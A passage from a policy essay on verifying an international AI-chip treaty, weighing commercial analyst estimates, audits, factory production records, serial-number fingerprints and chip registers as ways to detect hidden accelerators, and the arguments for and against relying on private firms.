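The cap depends on where American chips end up, which sellers' records can get wrong. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through intermediaries and partly estimates who the final users are. If a smuggler bought 1,000 H200s in the US and shipped them to China, Nvidia's records might still count them as American, which would raise the legal limit for China by 500. The Bureau of Industry and Security at least has legal power over Nvidia and can demand its documents. A treaty body would need the parties to give it similar powers over companies in their territory.

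### Opening the closed models

A treaty body could try to make the commercial estimates more trustworthy, for example through a confidential audit similar to the outside reviews of oil price agencies. The auditor would check whether the firm had followed its own method and compare old versions of its workbook with later disclosures, but couldn't tell whether a contact had lied. The most useful result would be a credible standard error, which every calculation above requires and the firms rarely publish. An auditor who examined two firms could also report how many contacts the firms shared, without naming them, which would help estimate the correlation.

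The body could go further and let its own inspectors see the inputs under a non-disclosure agreement, but this would put the firms' contacts at greater risk. The inspectors would come from the member states. China would be one of the most important members, and someone who leaks figures from a Chinese memory maker has most to fear from the Chinese government. A court can enforce a non-disclosure agreement against an inspector, but hardly against a state that has persuaded the inspector to talk. Firms would probably refuse to name their contacts, and if they agreed, the contacts might stop talking. It would be more realistic for firms to share their calculations without the names.

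The body could also commission its own model, perhaps starting from Epoch AI's published code. It could then define an accelerator in the agreement's terms, choose whether to count chips at packaging or delivery, and keep every old version. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar choice about verification technology, where openness builds trust but also lets cheats learn what to avoid. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret, and the body could do the same with its model. On its own, the model would be no more accurate than the commercial ones, because it would need the same guesses about yields, prices and customers. It would become much more accurate if companies had to supply the real figures.

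### Records from the factories

Tracking AI chips is practical because so few companies design and make them. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of an online version of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register that follows each chip from factory to destruction to the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material. It describes such a register as feasible in the near term and the analysis of trade data as feasible now.

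For existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. National authorities would see all the records, while international inspectors could check samples. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

A treaty body could also check different companies' records against one another. Each Nvidia B200 needs two processor dies and eight memory stacks. Anyone hiding 100,000 B200s would have to explain 200,000 dies missing from TSMC's records and 800,000 stacks missing from the records of memory makers, which are separate companies in different countries. Commercial supply-side estimates make the same comparison, but they use guessed quantities, with errors large enough to hide 100,000 chips. Certified quantities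 would be accurate enough to reveal a gap of that size.

A manufacturer could hide some working chips by reporting them as defective. If TSMC starts a million packages and 10% fail, it discards 100,000. Reporting a failure rate of 11% would free 10,000 working chips for a secret cluster, and no outsider would find 11% surprising. Inspectors would therefore need to see the failed packages, or at least watch their destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could cheaply buy chips that break in use and certify that they were destroyed rather than repaired.

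Serial numbers would make the records harder to falsify. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes how this could work. Under an industry standard, the factory burns an identifier into each die, typically giving its production lot, its wafer and its position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. TSMC would list all the identifiers and publish only a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. Changing any entry later would change the fingerprint, so TSMC couldn't delete chips from its records unnoticed. The fingerprint reveals no production volumes, and TSMC could show the list itself to cleared inspectors if a treaty required it.

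The proposal assumes that TSMC already keeps such a list, which is likely but not confirmed. The fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the list since the fingerprint was published, so a list that was false from the start would pass. nacicankaya argues that TSMC should act soon, before anyone has a strong reason to falsify the record. The analyst firms could do the same at almost no cost. If SemiAnalysis or IDC published a fingerprint of its current workbook, a future treaty body could buy that version and know that nobody had adjusted it to suit a dispute.

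Production records show what a factory made but not who has it now. TSMC's list would include the dies that Huawei bought through a shell company, but would attribute them to the wrong customer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms such as regular location checks. The bill would also require exporters to report evidence of diversion. *The Closing Window* goes further and proposes chips that work only while they can prove where they are. Neither proposal would help much in locating the millions of chips already sold. Some of those could report their location after a software update, but Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install it.

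Someone would have to update the register as chips change hands. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a forum post, proposes an international non-profit to maintain a list of AI chips and their owners. The register would start with large gaps, and a treaty body could use commercial estimates to gauge roughly how large they were.

The most important gap would be China's own production of dies at SMIC and of memory at CXMT. The body would need certified records from both companies, but their government would be the party under examination. Outside estimates would be one of the few independent checks on those records, although they have disagreed most about Huawei.

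### The strongest case for relying on the firms

When an agreement takes effect, the treaty body will have declarations but no register and few inspectors. Analyst firms will already have years of quarterly figures by chip and by buyer. A government can tell its companies what to declare, but it can't easily change what a Taiwanese server maker told an analyst three years earlier. The old estimates are especially valuable for this reason, and because nobody can go back and collect such data again.

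The firms' secrecy about their sources would make cheating harder, because a government that doesn't know which of its suppliers talk to SemiAnalysis or DIGITIMES can't be sure which deliveries it has to disguise. Even an imprecise estimate would limit the scale of cheating, since the test above would almost certainly detect ten million hidden H100-equivalents.

Smaller countries have another reason to want commercial estimates. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the US to watch China and on China to watch the US. That works only as long as the two remain rivals in this respect. A commercial estimate would give other members a figure that neither government produced.

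### The strongest case against

The arithmetic is a serious objection, but better data could reduce it. It would be harder to change who controls the firms. SemiAnalysis and IDC are American, Omdia is based in London and has an American-listed parent, TechInsights is Canadian, and TrendForce and DIGITIMES are Taiwanese. China would have to accept judgments about its chips from companies based in the US, allied countries and Taiwan, and it would have grounds to reject an unfavourable finding even if it was correct.

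Governments and companies could influence these firms. The firms' main customers are investors and technology companies, some of which would gain or lose billions of dollars from a finding that a country had broken the agreement. A treaty body paying $45,000 a year for a TrendForce subscription would be a minor customer. The US government could press an American firm to withhold figures on American data centers. The US and China could also cut off information. China has already forbidden its companies and citizens to deal with TechInsights, and could extend the ban to other firms in a day. If relations broke down, when the treaty body would need the data most, the US government could forbid American firms to sell to it.

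Adding Chinese firms to the panel might not make its average more accurate, though it would make the panel look more balanced. The Chinese government could press those firms at least as easily, so the average would combine figures from two sets of firms, each under pressure from its own side.

If an estimate could trigger an inspection, a government that wanted to hide chips would also have a reason to distort the estimates, by placing misleading orders or feeding the firms false information through supposed insiders. The estimates' past accuracy would then no longer be a guide to their future accuracy.

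The firms also have much better data on some parties than on others. Nvidia, TSMC and Broadcom publish audited accounts, while Huawei discloses far less. A treaty body that relied on commercial estimates would therefore notice smaller discrepancies in American declarations than in Chinese ones, and a party could make cheating harder to detect by publishing less. Only a duty to supply records, applied equally to Huawei, SMIC, Nvidia and TSMC, would remove that advantage.
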